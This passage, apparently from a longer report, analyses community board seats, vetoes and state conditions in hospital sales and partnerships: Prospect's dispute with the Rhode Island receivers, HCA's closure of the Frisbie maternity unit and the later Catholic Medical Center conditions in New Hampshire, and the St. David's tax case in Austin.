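Meanwhile the state was getting better information than the part-owner. Prospect sent records of its capital spending to the attorney general in May 2019, when the monitor asked for them. Del Sesto's lawyers got them from the attorney general's office in January 2020. In November 2019 Prospect applied to the state health department for approval of a change in its parent's ownership, in which Lee and another executive, David Topper, would buy out the private equity firm Leonard Green. The receivers, Hemmendinger and Del Sesto, did not find out until March 2020. They objected to the deal, but at the health department's hearing that July they spoke only as members of the public.

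On 21 July 2020 Judge Brian Stern ruled on the 11 categories of documents still in dispute. He ordered Prospect to produce five in full and two in part, denied the request for two, and deferred the last two until Prospect had corrected its financial statements. He also held that the operating agreement gave the Community Board full access to the company's books and records, which Prospect had not contested. He gave Prospect 60 days to comply. Once the Community Board had the documents, it would have a further 60 days to decide whether to exercise its put option.

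Prospect delivered 2,428 pages at 8.37 pm on the last day. According to Wistow and colleagues, at least 994 of them were invoices and requisitions that the receivers already had from the attorney general. Prospect had left out the correspondence and summaries that would have explained them. It had also blacked out some passages without the required explanation, and did not reply when the receivers asked for a date to inspect the books. In October the receivers asked Stern to penalise Prospect by treating as proven that it had made none of the required long-term contributions.

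The receivers have the stronger argument about access, since two court orders had largely favored them by then, but their claim about the money looks much weaker. Prospect's lawyer had told the court in June that the records showed the full $50 million. In December 2020 Affiliated Monitors reported to the attorney general that Prospect had spent about $63.8 million on long-term projects, slightly more than its commitment, which had risen to about $62 million after the sale of some properties. The monitor had also struggled to get information on time, and wrote that Prospect did not seem focused on collecting evidence of its compliance until the attorney general pressed for it. If the monitor was right about the spending, Prospect withheld records that would have helped its own case.

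### Four new directors ask when the board meets

The day after Stern's ruling, Hemmendinger removed all four Category A directors. He and Del Sesto had alleged in an amended complaint that these directors had breached their duties to the joint company. The case ended before any court ruled on the allegation, and the settlement included no admission of fault. The directors' testimony to the attorney general suggests they knew very little about the parent's finances, but that falls short of proving a breach.

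Their replacements were James Aceto, an accountant; William Lynch, a lawyer; Marc Weinberg, a doctor; and James Riley. Jeffrey Liebman, the joint company's chief executive, contacted them to arrange a first meeting. On 25 August Hemmendinger sent him a list of what they wanted to see before it. In early October Hemmendinger told the court the outcome of ten requests, which the table groups together.

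| What the new directors asked for | What they had by 6 October 2020 |
|---|---|
| A date and an agenda for a first meeting with the chief executive | No date; Prospect's lawyer offered to schedule the meeting once they signed its forms |
| The schedule of board meetings | Nothing |
| Accounts for the year to date | Nothing |
| Revised financial statements that Prospect had filed with the state | Nothing from Prospect; the directors found them on the regulator's website |
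| The documents authorising and justifying the application to change the parent's ownership | Nothing |
| Policies that apply to directors | A 2019 conflict-of-interest policy written for employees and medical staff |
| Proof that the company's liability insurance covered them, and a copy of the policy | No proof and no copy |
| Minutes of every board meeting since June 2014 | Nothing |

Prospect would not hand over anything more until the directors signed a disclosure form based on the 2019 policy and a separate confidentiality agreement. The directors refused to sign either. They pointed out that the 2019 policy did not cover directors, and instead completed the form attached to a 2011 policy, which the operating agreement had adopted and which already required confidentiality.

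The dispute over insurance was more threatening. A volunteer or part-time director who loses liability insurance may have to pay for a lawsuit personally. On 18 September Prospect's insurance broker wrote that directors who broke the operating agreement's rules could create problems with their coverage, and that insurers might choose to exclude them. The next day a Prospect lawyer forwarded the letter to the board. In her covering email she went further and told the directors that the insurance "will not" cover actions contrary to the agreement. Hemmendinger accused Prospect of giving the broker false information to intimidate the new directors.

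The joint company's lawyer, Mark Russo, denied that his client wanted to stop the directors from doing their jobs. He was concerned that confidential papers would pass through them to Hemmendinger and Del Sesto, who both had lawsuits pending against the company. He wrote that he would not let the board become "a conduit for a form of discovery", and he offered to release the documents as soon as the directors signed. He also suggested that Hemmendinger ask the court for instructions.

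Prospect had some reason to worry that the directors would pass on confidential papers. Hemmendinger had chosen the directors, was writing letters for them, and was suing the company whose papers they wanted. In the Delaware case described earlier, a company accused an investor's director of passing on this kind of confidential material. Hemmendinger swore that he had never asked the directors for anything confidential, and the directors acknowledged that they could not share the company's litigation strategy with its opponents. A judge might well have approved a confidentiality agreement. But the worry about leaks can't explain why Prospect withheld the dates of board meetings or a copy of the insurance policy, neither of which would have helped anyone suing it.

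Prospect then asked the court to hold Del Sesto in contempt. A 2018 order had required him to give 20 days' notice before using the Community Board's rights, and Prospect alleged that he had secretly directed Hemmendinger to replace the directors and use the new ones to gather evidence. Prospect also asked the court to order Hemmendinger to withdraw his objection to the change of ownership. Hemmendinger answered that he had acted on his own and that the notice rule did not apply to him. He added that Prospect's only evidence was his letter appointing the directors, which did not mention gathering documents.

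By November the directors had hired their own lawyer, Matthew Oliverio. They had no budget for him, so they asked Hemmendinger to pay his bills and then try to recover the money from Prospect. Hemmendinger asked the court for permission, calling separate counsel essential. It is not clear whether Stern ever ruled on this request, the contempt motion or the receivers' demand for penalties. The parties settled at the end of December.

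### The settlement bought out the seats

Under the agreement of 30 December 2020, attached to the Rhode Island Superior Court's *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2021), the pension plan was to receive $30 million, with $27.25 million coming from Prospect and the rest from a pension services firm that Del Sesto had also sued. The parties allocated $4 million of Prospect's money to the Community Board's 15 percent stake in the joint company and $1 million to the board's other interests in the company, including its legal claims. Prospect admitted no wrongdoing.

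The price of the stake implies that the whole Rhode Island company was worth about $27 million, but the buyout by Lee and Topper implied a value of about $20 million for the entire parent company, which owned 17 hospitals. Both figures come from privately negotiated prices, and it's hard to know how an independent appraiser would have valued either company. The appraisal procedure in the operating agreement was never used because the Community Board never exercised its put option.

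Hemmendinger also had to deliver a written promise from each of the four new directors not to attend board meetings while the courts considered the settlement. Prospect agreed to protect the directors against any claim arising from their inaction and to pay each of them $1,000 a month, backdated to their appointment in July. The money would come from a $50,000 fund, enough to pay all four for about a year.

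The receivers had to withdraw their objections to the change of ownership, tell both regulators that they had none, and give no further testimony unless the law compelled them. Each side promised to say nothing to the press that might cast doubt on the other's honesty, solvency or quality of care. The attorney general, who was still reviewing the buyout, therefore lost the deal's best-informed opponents several months before he decided, although his staff had already questioned some of the former community directors under oath and later questioned others.

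The bargain was reasonable for the pensioners. Hemmendinger's legal duty was to them, and $27 million from Prospect was worth far more to the plan than four seats on the board of a company that lost money every year. But the bargain also ended the reserved seats, and no patient or town had a say in it. The court dismissed CCCB v. Lee on 7 September 2021, after the money had been paid.

### From a co-owner's right to a state condition

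Attorney General Peter Neronha approved the buyout of Leonard Green on 1 June 2021, with much heavier conditions than those of 2014. Prospect and Leonard Green had to set aside $80 million for the Rhode Island hospitals. Prospect had to cover the hospitals' operating losses for five years and give up its management fee. It also had to reform the local board's practices and appoint community members to it. Neronha also required proper by-laws and training for directors.

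The hospitals therefore still had community directors, but the legal basis for their seats had changed. A part-owner had held a contractual right to appoint the Category A directors, which it could give up for money. The state required the new community members as a condition of the attorney general's approval, and no private settlement could release Prospect from that condition. But there was no longer a separate owner with its own right to see the books and to sue.

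In November 2023 the attorney general asked the superior court to order Prospect to comply with the decision, alleging violations of 11 conditions. The hospitals' bills more than 90 days overdue had grown from about $11 million in March to over $24 million by the end of October. Employees had told his office that surgeons were cancelling operations because the hospitals could not get supplies, and a heating and cooling contractor had complained of $108,000 in unpaid invoices. The state's financial consultant also reviewed the hospitals' figures every quarter. The local board has no visible part in the petition as a source of information or an ally, even though a hospital board should hear early about problems like unpaid suppliers.

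By 2024 Prospect wanted to sell the two hospitals to the nonprofit Centurion Foundation. The attorney general required the buyer to reserve 40 percent of the board seats for independent directors from the community and to have a separate patient and family board. Forty percent is less than the half that the Community Board had in 2014, and the other directors could outvote the community directors on anything that needs only a majority. But independence may matter more than the extra seats, given how little the Category A directors achieved with an even split. The sale had still not closed when Prospect filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, so the buyer had not yet had to seat any community directors.

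## Frisbie and Catholic Medical Center: local trustees under HCA in New Hampshire

HCA bought two nonprofit hospitals in New Hampshire about five years apart, and the Charitable Trusts Unit of the state attorney general's department reviewed both sales. At Frisbie Memorial Hospital in Rochester, sold in 2020, a local foundation could fill seats on the hospital's board of trustees and half the seats on a separate advisory board that had a consent right. HCA still moved to close the maternity unit about halfway through the five years it had promised to keep it. The sale of Catholic Medical Center in Manchester, which the state approved in January 2025, gave local trustees less power than the Frisbie sale had and gave the state more.

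### The seats and the veto in Rochester

Frisbie was an 88-bed hospital with operating losses of $24.2 million in fiscal 2017, $20.2 million in 2018 and $15.7 million in 2019, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Proposed Acquisition Transaction Involving Frisbie Memorial Hospital and FMH Health Services, LLC* (2020). Its trustees asked ten health care organisations for proposals, received three and chose HCA, which paid $67 million through a subsidiary. After debts and an escrow, the successor foundation, later renamed the Greater Rochester Community Health Foundation, was due to receive less than $12 million at closing. The state thought Frisbie would probably not survive without the sale, so it had little reason to refuse.

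Frisbie Memorial Hospital and FMH Health Services' *Asset Purchase Agreement* (2019) let the foundation appoint three voting members of the hospital's board of trustees for ten years. These appointees had to live or work in Strafford County, and HCA could reject a candidate on reasonable grounds. The state added a condition that the foundation and HCA nominate equal numbers of trustees, at least three each. The trustees themselves would nominate the remaining members from the hospital's medical staff. The foundation's trustees therefore needed support from the doctors to win a contested vote.

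It is much less clear what these trustees could decide. The contract section that created their seats gave them no veto, and they had no role under section 7.11, which protected hospital services.

HCA needed the advisory board's approval to change its promises on services, capital projects or charity care, and had to report to the board each year on whether it had kept them. The board had six members, three appointed by the foundation and three by HCA, which could appoint its own employees. A proposal needed a majority of each group, so any two of the foundation's three members could block it.

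HCA promised to keep five services for five years: emergency care, inpatient surgery, inpatient medicine, behavioural health, and labour and delivery. Section 7.11 allowed HCA to end a service early in a case of force majeure, as at Mission, or if the advisory board decided that ending it was best for the hospital and the community. HCA could also declare a "Contingency" without the advisory board's agreement.

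The list of contingencies was long. HCA could end a service if:

- the hospital lacked the qualified doctors or clinical staff to provide it;
- average monthly patient numbers over 18 months fell below 67 percent of their level in the year before the sale, for reasons outside HCA's reasonable control;
- patient numbers became too low to match the median safety and quality at HCA's hospital in Portsmouth, or the service fell short of that standard for any other reason;
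- the service lost money for 12 consecutive months after the first anniversary of the sale;
- the law changed in certain ways, or the community's needs changed, for instance because another provider had begun to offer the service.

HCA had most of these exits in Rochester from the day of the sale, whereas at the Asheville hospital it gets a comparable exit only after ten years.

HCA had to notify the foundation of a contingency, which became final unless the foundation disputed it within 30 days. If the two sides could not agree, an accounting firm would settle disputes about the size of a financial loss, and most other disputes would go to arbitration. After receiving HCA's annual report, the foundation had 90 days to object to any suspected breach, or it lost the right to complain about that year.

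In 2020 the New Hampshire Department of Justice wrote that it was concerned HCA might try to discontinue services within 24 months of the sale. It left the contingencies in place but tried to make them easier to challenge. HCA had to tell the director of charitable trusts if it gave notice that it was ending a service, and to pay up to $15,000 for lawyers, accountants or other advisers to the foundation or the advisory board. Another condition, set more than two years before the closure, provided for the possible loss of maternity care. The contract barred the sellers from competing with HCA for five years, but the state lifted the bar for labour and delivery if HCA stopped offering it.

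### Closing the maternity unit

On 29 July 2022 HCA's subsidiary sent the state a copy of a letter telling the foundation that it had decided to end labour and delivery at Frisbie. The state had approved the sale on 3 February 2020, so HCA was at most two and a half years into its five-year promise. The timing fits the exception for financial losses. HCA could not count losses from the first year after the sale and needed 12 months of losses after that, so it could not use the exception until the second anniversary of the sale. The letter came within six months of that date.

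Attorney General John Formella opened a review on 8 August. According to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Attorney General Initiates Review of Compliance with Report on Transaction* (2022), his office asked whether HCA had made a good-faith effort to avoid the contingency, and whether the financial summary sent with the notice was detailed enough to prove that one had occurred. The state had a weaker basis for the first question than for the second, because the 2019 contract required reasonable detail in a contingency notice, but neither section 7.11 nor the definition of a contingency required HCA to try to prevent one.

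In its public explanation, HCA put less weight on money. Frisbie's chief executive, Tim Jones, said in the state's announcement of the settlement that fewer babies were being born at the hospital and across the region, and that obstetric and gynaecological staff had left. HCA would move deliveries to its Portsmouth hospital, 28 miles away by the state's count, and to other local providers. Jones also said HCA had invested nearly $27 million in Frisbie since buying it.

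These reasons are plausible. Frisbie delivered only about 100 babies a year when HCA bought it, and small maternity units were closing under other owners too. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Following a long line of N.H. hospitals, Frisbie Memorial Hospital in Rochester* (2022) cited an Urban Institute study that counted at least nine other closures in the state since 2000. But neither reason shows that HCA met the contract's terms. To meet the 67 percent test, for example, births would have had to fall to an average of fewer than about 67 a year. The state did not publish the number of births in 2022 or the size of the unit's losses.

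The foundation objected to the closure. It is unclear whether the trustees it had nominated also objected, or whether the hospital's board voted on it. The state's announcements of the review and the settlement do not mention the trustees or the advisory board.

The parties settled on 7 March 2023. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Settlement reached regarding closure of labor and delivery services* (2023) put the value to the foundation at $2.75 million, but only $750,000 of this was new money from HCA. The foundation already held the other $2 million, and HCA agreed to lift restrictions on spending it. The sale contract had barred the foundation from spending its capital for ten years, so HCA was probably giving up a restriction it had negotiated itself.

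In return, the foundation withdrew its objection, and the state closed its review without announcing whether HCA had broken its promise. The settlement did not require HCA to keep delivering babies in Rochester. Betsey Andrews Parker, who chaired the foundation's board, supported the agreement and said the foundation wanted the community to have access to maternity care.

### Whose powers made a difference

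The local veto probably played no part in the outcome. HCA needed the advisory board's consent only to be released from a promise that still bound it, and by declaring a contingency, it claimed that the promise no longer applied. The dispute ended in a settlement. If the foundation had instead taken it to an accountant or arbitrator and won, HCA would have had to keep the unit open or ask the advisory board for permission to close it, and two local members could have refused.

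The foundation's trustees had even fewer options. They might have learned of the plan early and warned the foundation, but there is no public sign that they did.

The state and the foundation got money from HCA, but the maternity unit still closed. Their contributions are hard to separate because HCA settled with both at once. The foundation had a contractual right to dispute the closure, and the state could investigate HCA publicly without going through arbitration. The state's review probably mattered more, because a small foundation with a $15,000 allowance for advisers was not much of a threat to a company of HCA's size. Without the unit's accounts, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the $750,000 was more or less than HCA saved by closing the unit early.

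The settlement also partly resembles the one in Rhode Island, where Prospect paid to end a dispute with the holder of the community's rights. The Rochester foundation was a health charity for the same area and could spend the money on local families. But it held the main right to contest the closure and was also paid to drop its objection. Pregnant women in Rochester had no separate say in whether to accept the settlement.

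### Manchester's weaker board

Catholic Medical Center was much larger, with 330 beds and more than 1,000 births a year, and in worse financial trouble. It lost $45.6 million in 2023 and $41.5 million in 2024, and owed about $160 million. HCA agreed to pay $110 million for it and to invest $200 million over ten years.

The Frisbie dispute came up early in the review. In August 2024 the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) asked Catholic Medical Center for records of any meetings between its board and former Frisbie directors or the Rochester foundation. It also asked what the board had discussed about North Carolina's lawsuit against HCA. Officials later toured Frisbie, where HCA showed them a new inpatient rehabilitation centre.

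In the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Proposed Acquisition Transaction Involving Catholic Medical Center and Manchester Health Services, LLC* (2025), the director of charitable trusts found that the signed contract did not meet the minimum legal requirements, partly because it did too little to protect maternity and other services. The hospital's trustees had approved the contract unanimously, but they could give officials few details of what they had done to ensure that HCA would keep its commitments. They believed that the risk of the hospital closing outweighed such questions. The state was also worried about bankruptcy, so it negotiated conditions instead of opposing the sale.

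The table compares the main governance terms and conditions with those at Frisbie.

| Subject | Frisbie, 2020 | Catholic Medical Center, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Local seats on the hospital's board | The foundation nominates as many trustees as HCA, and at least three, for ten years | All the first trustees must live in southern New Hampshire; the Catholic bishop can nominate three |
| Trustees' say over services | No role under the services clause | Advice on quality of care, budgets and capital spending |
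| Local consent right | The advisory board must approve changes to HCA's promises | The state's report describes none |
| Length of the promise to keep services | Five years | Ten years |
| Closing maternity because of losses | Allowed after 12 months of losses, counted from the first anniversary | Not allowed in the first five years |
| Effort HCA must make before ending a service | None specified | Good-faith efforts to solve the problem |
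| Notice of a closure | HCA must notify the foundation and the state | HCA must notify the foundation and the state, and give the state, the public and affected patients at least 45 days' warning |
| Annual compliance report | To the foundation and the advisory board | To the foundation and the state, which can also question a senior executive |
| Enforcement by the state | The conditions don't mention it | The state can enforce the conditions and HCA's main promises in a state court |
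| Money for advisers | Up to $15,000 | Up to $15,000 |

The new board in Manchester has the same title as the one in Rochester, but the state described it as "merely advisory in nature" and "fully beholden to HCA's authority". The board can make recommendations about the budget, but HCA can ignore them. A separate agreement on the hospital's Catholic identity gives the bishop the right to nominate three trustees, who are also advisers.

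Officials did not explain why Manchester should have a weaker local body than Rochester. They reported that residents repeatedly asked for oversight of HCA, and listed this among the four main concerns about the sale. They responded by obtaining enforcement powers for the state. Neither list of conditions includes an independent monitor, so in Manchester the state relies on HCA's notices, its annual report and meetings with hospital executives.

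### What the state learned from Frisbie

Several of the 2025 conditions look like responses to the Rochester closure, and in two cases officials made the connection. The New Hampshire Department of Justice wrote that Frisbie had made it more concerned about maternity care at Catholic Medical Center, and that the added protections eased its worries about HCA's past conduct at Frisbie. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the limit on citing financial losses was meant to prevent a repeat of Frisbie.

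Officials also cited the Frisbie dispute, and service cuts by a different owner at Exeter Hospital, to explain why the state needed its own power to enforce the contract. If HCA ends a protected service, the successor foundation in Manchester can only take its complaint to an accounting firm or to arbitration, while the state can go straight to court.

The requirement to make good-faith efforts closes the gap the state faced in 2022. Officials thought the Manchester contract, too, left it unclear whether HCA had to try to retain staff or keep up patient numbers. HCA must now try to solve the problem, and reasonably conclude that it cannot, before it gives notice of a contingency. The state also tightened the list of protected services. The contract had promised "pregnancy services", which HCA might have claimed to provide by offering only prenatal check-ups. The final wording includes labour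 and delivery.

Other conditions had already applied at Frisbie. HCA had to notify the state of closures there too, and the amount for advisers stayed at $15,000, although Catholic Medical Center has almost four times as many beds as Frisbie.

The new terms would have made the Frisbie closure harder but not impossible. HCA could not have relied on the unit's losses in 2022, but it could still have cited a staff shortage or a large enough fall in births, the two problems Jones described in 2023. Both exceptions remain available in Manchester. Staffing is the more immediate risk there, because births would have to drop by about a third from more than 1,000 a year. During the state's review, Dartmouth Health, a nonprofit hospital system, announced that it would withdraw the doctors who delivered babies at Catholic Medical Center. If HCA can't replace them, the state may have to persuade a judge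 that the company did not try hard enough.

HCA can also cite losses again after the first five years, when half of the ten-year promise remains. The condition doesn't specify whether losses from the fifth year count towards the required 12 months. If they do, HCA could give notice as soon as the sixth year begins.

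## St. David's in Austin: when half the seats amount to control

Since 1996, HCA has shared a group of hospitals in Austin, Texas, with a local nonprofit, St. David's, rather than buying them outright as it has done elsewhere. Each side appoints half of the governing board. The IRS decided that St. David's had ceded control of its hospitals to HCA and was therefore no longer a charity for tax purposes. The dispute went to court, where judges examined the nonprofit's powers one at a time to decide, in effect, whether the 1996 deal had been a conversion.

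### The 1996 partnership

St. David's incorporated in 1925 as a community-owned hospital, and the IRS recognised it as tax-exempt in 1938. In the 1990s it ran into financial trouble and looked for a partner. Columbia/HCA, as HCA was then called, already had hospitals in Austin's suburbs and wanted to expand into the city centre. St. David's put all its hospitals and other medical facilities into a new partnership, and HCA added its own facilities in the area.

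St. David's owned 45.9 percent of the partnership and HCA's subsidiaries owned 54.1 percent, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *St. David's Health Care System, Inc. v. United States of America*. One HCA subsidiary was the managing partner, and another, Galen Health Care, ran the hospitals day to day.

Such joint ventures were controversial. A critic quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Rules on Hospital Partnerships* argued that a joint venture gave a for-profit chain as much control as full ownership would, for about half the price.

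### Why control decided the tax question

Federal tax law exempts a charity only if it operates "exclusively" for charitable purposes. Courts read this as "primarily", but a charity still fails the test if a substantial part of its activity serves another purpose. Because St. David's had put all its hospitals into the partnership, both sides agreed the courts had to look at what the partnership did.

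St. David's wanted the courts to judge it by its services. The partnership's emergency rooms treated people whether or not they could pay, its hospitals were open to any qualified doctor, and St. David's spent its share of the profits on research grants and health programmes. These are features of the "community benefit standard", which the IRS has used for nonprofit hospitals since 1969. The government replied that once St. David's gave up control, it could no longer ensure that the hospitals mainly served its charitable purpose.

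In *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, agreed with the government about the test. Judge Emilio Garza wrote that St. David's would probably have won if it only had to show that the partnership did some charitable work. But it also had to show that the partnership did not substantially serve HCA's interest in profit. To judge this, the court looked at who controlled the partnership. If the for-profit partner has formal or effective control, a court presumes that the business serves that partner's interests. If the nonprofit has kept control, the court presumes that the business mainly serves charity.

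Garza thought the negotiations gave another reason for caution. St. David's had needed a deal to survive financially, while HCA only wanted to enter a new market, so St. David's might have accepted most of HCA's demands without giving much priority to its charitable aims.

### The IRS's two model ventures

The court took the factors it examined from the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998). A revenue ruling is a published statement of how the agency applies tax law to given facts, and this one describes two imaginary hospital ventures. In both, a nonprofit puts its hospital into a company it owns jointly with a for-profit chain, and the owners share profits in proportion to what they put in. The nonprofit plans to appoint community leaders who have no business dealings with the hospital to its board seats. The ventures differ in the following ways.

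| Feature | Nonprofit keeps its exemption | Nonprofit loses its exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The nonprofit appoints three of five members | The nonprofit appoints three of six |
| Decisions that need a board vote | Budgets, payments to the owners, key executives, buying or selling facilities, contracts above a set value, changes in services, and renewing or ending the management contract | Budgets, payments to the owners above a required minimum, key executives, and unusually large contracts |
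| Manager | A company unrelated to either owner; both sides must agree to renew its five-year contract | A subsidiary of the chain, which can renew its own five-year contract |
| Officers | The board chooses them, so the nonprofit's three members can decide | The nonprofit agrees at the outset to a chief executive and a chief financial officer who have worked for the chain |
| Priority for charity | Board members must put the community's health before profit | None stated |

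In the venture with six board members, the nonprofit could not start a programme to meet a new health need unless at least one of the chain's appointees agreed. The nonprofit's appointees would get most of their information from executives who had worked for the chain. The manager could sign all but the largest contracts without asking the board. Both ventures paid a management fee based on revenue, and the IRS did not object to it.

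The Austin partnership fell between these models. It had an evenly split board and an HCA subsidiary as manager, like the venture that failed, but its contract contained a charitable obligation and gave St. David's several powers that the failed venture's nonprofit lacked.

### Redlands and its surgery centre

In 1999, a year after the ruling, the U.S. Tax Court considered a real venture with an even split in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. The nonprofit's only activity was its share in an outpatient surgery centre in Redlands, California. It named two of the four managing directors, and a subsidiary of the for-profit chain Surgical Care Affiliates named the others. The nonprofit's directors used their votes to stop the chain from moving all of the local hospital's outpatient surgery to the centre, from adding operations that required an overnight stay, and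 from buying equipment for a type of eye surgery.

Judge Thornton still held that the nonprofit had ceded effective control. Its directors could stop the centre from expanding, but they could not make it respond to new health needs or change its prices. The centre gave no free care to the poor. An affiliate of the chain managed it under a contract of at least 15 years, and the nonprofit could not send a termination notice without a vote from one of the chain's directors. If the directors deadlocked, most disputes could go to arbitrators, who were not required to consider charity. A separate agreement let the nonprofit's parent supervise the quality of care, but it ended after a year, and Thornton saw no evidence that anyone had tried to negotiate a new one. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit affirmed the decision in 2001, in a brief opinion that Justia has published.

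### The Austin powers, one by one

Judge James Nowlin of the district court ruled for St. David's in June 2002 without a trial. He wrote that it was "difficult to imagine a corporate structure more protective" of a charitable purpose. In November 2003 the Fifth Circuit read the same contracts and had doubts about almost every power he had relied on.

The partnership agreement said that the manager "shall" run the hospitals according to the community benefit standard. The hospitals had to accept patients on Medicare and Medicaid, treat emergencies regardless of ability to pay, keep their medical staffs open to qualified doctors, and offer public health education. The government complained that the clause did not expressly rank charity above profit. Garza thought the wording was strong enough but was less sure that St. David's could enforce it. St. David's said it could sue for specific performance,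 the remedy that North Carolina later sought against HCA in Asheville. Garza doubted that St. David's would go to court every time Galen made a decision that seemed to conflict with the standard.

A board proposal needed a majority of the governors on each side, so St. David's could veto anything that came to a vote. The board handled major matters such as approving annual budgets, hiring a chief executive, changing the partnership's mission, selling nearly all its assets, and borrowing more than 10 percent of their value. St. David's could not use its seats to overrule Galen on anything outside the board's authority. Nowlin had given weight to St. David's right to name the chairman, who he thought would have great control over the agenda. Garza replied that the chairman could not act without the rest of the board.

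The government also questioned how independent the nonprofit's appointees were, because two of them were doctors at the partnership's hospitals. Garza accepted that the partnership might not have a true community board, but said a hospital could meet the community benefit standard without one.

St. David's chose the first chief executive, subject to approval by HCA's governors. Either side could dismiss the chief executive without the other's agreement, but hiring a successor required votes from both. Nowlin thought the right to dismiss gave St. David's a good deal of influence over daily operations.

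Garza looked at how St. David's had used its right to dismiss the chief executive. The agreement required the chief executive to give the board a report on charity care every year. Apparently nobody prepared one for 1996, or for any later year until the IRS had begun its audit in 1998. St. David's did not claim to have punished the chief executive for this. Garza wrote that if St. David's could not enforce a provision specifically on charity care, there were "serious doubts" about its ability to keep the hospitals to their charitable purpose. This is probably the most damaging evidence in the opinion, because the reports should have been easy to demand and St. David's needed no vote from HCA to dismiss the chief executive.

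Galen's management contract ran until 2050, as long as an HCA affiliate was still a general partner. Galen's fee included 1 percent of the partnership's net revenue. Garza expected Galen to favour its parent company, and thought that such a long contract might make it less responsive to complaints. But the governors appointed by St. David's could end the contract on their own if Galen did anything likely to endanger the nonprofit's tax exemption, a right the Redlands nonprofit lacked. Garza accepted that this gave St. David's some authority over the manager. He was unsure whether St. David's would use it without HCA's consent, or could then get a manager who put charity first.

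Nowlin had read the agreement as letting St. David's dissolve the partnership if the hospitals stopped meeting the community benefit standard. Under Garza's much narrower reading, St. David's could ask for dissolution only if a later change in the law made its participation incompatible with its tax-exempt status, and a lawyer acceptable to both sides had to confirm this.

HCA also had little reason to take seriously a threat to dissolve the partnership. If it dissolved, neither partner could compete in the Austin area for two years. HCA would still have its hospitals in the rest of the country, but St. David's worked only in Austin and would, in effect, cease to exist.

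### Blocking a decision and making the venture act

Garza's main objection to the even split was that St. David's could stop the board from acting but could not make it act. If HCA wanted the partnership to take on a very large loan, the governors appointed by St. David's could block it. But if those governors wanted to open a clinic for uninsured patients, HCA's governors could block that too.

As in Rhode Island, a deadlock leaves the company's own affiliate running the hospitals, so HCA can often get what it wants without a new decision. A veto helps a nonprofit most against a large, visible change that someone has to propose, and much less against slow neglect or unmet needs.

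St. David's can dismiss the chief executive and end Galen's contract without HCA's votes, so these rights go further than a veto. They let St. David's put pressure on HCA to heed its wishes, and Nowlin had a point when he wrote that voting strength "is more than just a numbers game". But St. David's can't choose replacements alone, and the value of these rights depends on whether HCA believes that St. David's would use them.

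Garza found enough doubt about the facts to require a trial, but he did not find that HCA was in control. He cancelled both Nowlin's judgment and Nowlin's order that the government pay about $950,000 in legal fees and costs.

### The jury's verdict

After the appeal, the chief executive of St. David's, Neal Kocurek, said he was confident of winning again, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Naked City* (2003). The jury had to decide only whether St. David's had ceded control to HCA, and St. David's had to prove that it more likely than not hadn't. The jury found for St. David's on 4 March 2004, according to Sullivan and Mack's *Court Decision and IRS Revenue Ruling Provide Additional Support* (2004). The government filed a notice of appeal in May to keep its options open and then dropped the case. Defeat could have cost St. David's nearly $40 million, according to *U.S. won't appeal jury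 verdict in St. David's case* (2004).

The jury gave no reasons, so it is hard to draw a general rule from the verdict. Mondaq's *Federal Jury Issues Taxpayer Favored Ruling in Whole Hospital Joint Venture* warned that a right to appoint the chairman or dismiss the chief executive would not always be enough for a nonprofit with half the board seats. The jurors evidently thought that St. David's powers were sufficient together, but nobody can tell which mattered most or whether any one would have been sufficient alone.

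The appeals court's test also remained in place after the verdict. Ten years later, Pillsbury (2014) wrote that practitioners treated majority control of the board as the standard for ventures involving a whole hospital. St. David's had won with only half the board seats, but a cautious lawyer would not advise another hospital to copy that structure.

Two months after the verdict, the IRS accepted an even split of board seats in Revenue Ruling 2004-51. As Sullivan and Mack describe it, a university and a company set up a joint business to train teachers by video, and each appointed three of the six board members. The university alone approved the curriculum, training materials and instructors, while the company alone chose the locations and approved the technical staff. Everything else needed the consent of both. The venture was only a small part of the university's work, so the ruling did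 not settle how much control a nonprofit needs when it has put its entire hospital into a partnership.

The university still had more power than an ordinary veto would have given it, because it could decide what the venture taught without any votes from the company. A hospital nonprofit with half the board seats could ask for similar authority over the subject it cared about most, such as sole control of the charity care policy. It could then introduce changes on that subject without the company's agreement.

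### What the partnership has produced

The partnership still exists, and it has made its nonprofit partner, now St. David's Foundation, very rich. Tax data in Siviq's *St David's Foundation* show that the foundation's assets grew from about $450 million in 2010 to $1.98 billion in 2024. Nearly all its income in 2024 was programme revenue, which came to $209.6 million, most of it presumably its share of the hospitals' earnings. It paid out about $86 million in grants, many of them to clinics, food pantries and housing groups in and around Austin. ADA Career Center's *St. David's Foundation* also lists a partner from Georgetown, north of Austin, alongside HCA and the foundation.

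There are some signs that the hospitals still operate under charitable rules. The partnership filed a charity care policy with Texas DSHS, the state health department, that provides free or reduced-price care for patients who cannot afford to pay. The policy is meant to comply with section 501(r) of the tax code, which sets financial assistance requirements for tax-exempt hospitals. The hospitals are also well regarded. CultureMap Austin's *4 Austin hospitals named best in Texas by U.S. News* (2026) reported that *U.S. News* named two of them among the four best in Austin for 2026–27, although a ranking is little evidence of who controls them.

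The evidence that the foundation has control is weaker. In its tax filing, it describes itself as an organisation that "controls hospitals", but it has an obvious reason to use that phrase, because it had to prove in court that it had not given up control. Its public accounts show how much money it received, but not whether its governors ever prevailed over HCA's in a dispute about a budget or a service. The partners also have less to disagree about when the hospitals earn this much.

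### A co-owner's advantages and temptations

St. David's is in a much stronger position than the advisory boards in Asheville and Rochester, mainly because HCA needs its votes every year to approve the partnership's budget. The advisory boards vote only on a few listed decisions. The annual budget also gives the nonprofit's governors a regular reason to ask for figures. And a partner's rights last as long as the partnership does, so HCA cannot wait for them to expire, as it could with a ten-year promise.

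The foundation can also afford to defend its rights. In 2024 it employed a general counsel and an assistant general counsel, while the Rochester foundation had only a small allowance for advisers. A co-owner can also sue over its own losses. Surgeons who own a Houston hospital in partnership with HCA sued the company in 2021 for allowing ten competing hospitals to offer similar services, and a jury awarded them all the damages they requested, The Texas Lawbook reported. In Asheville, by contrast, HCA would owe nothing for past years even if it lost.

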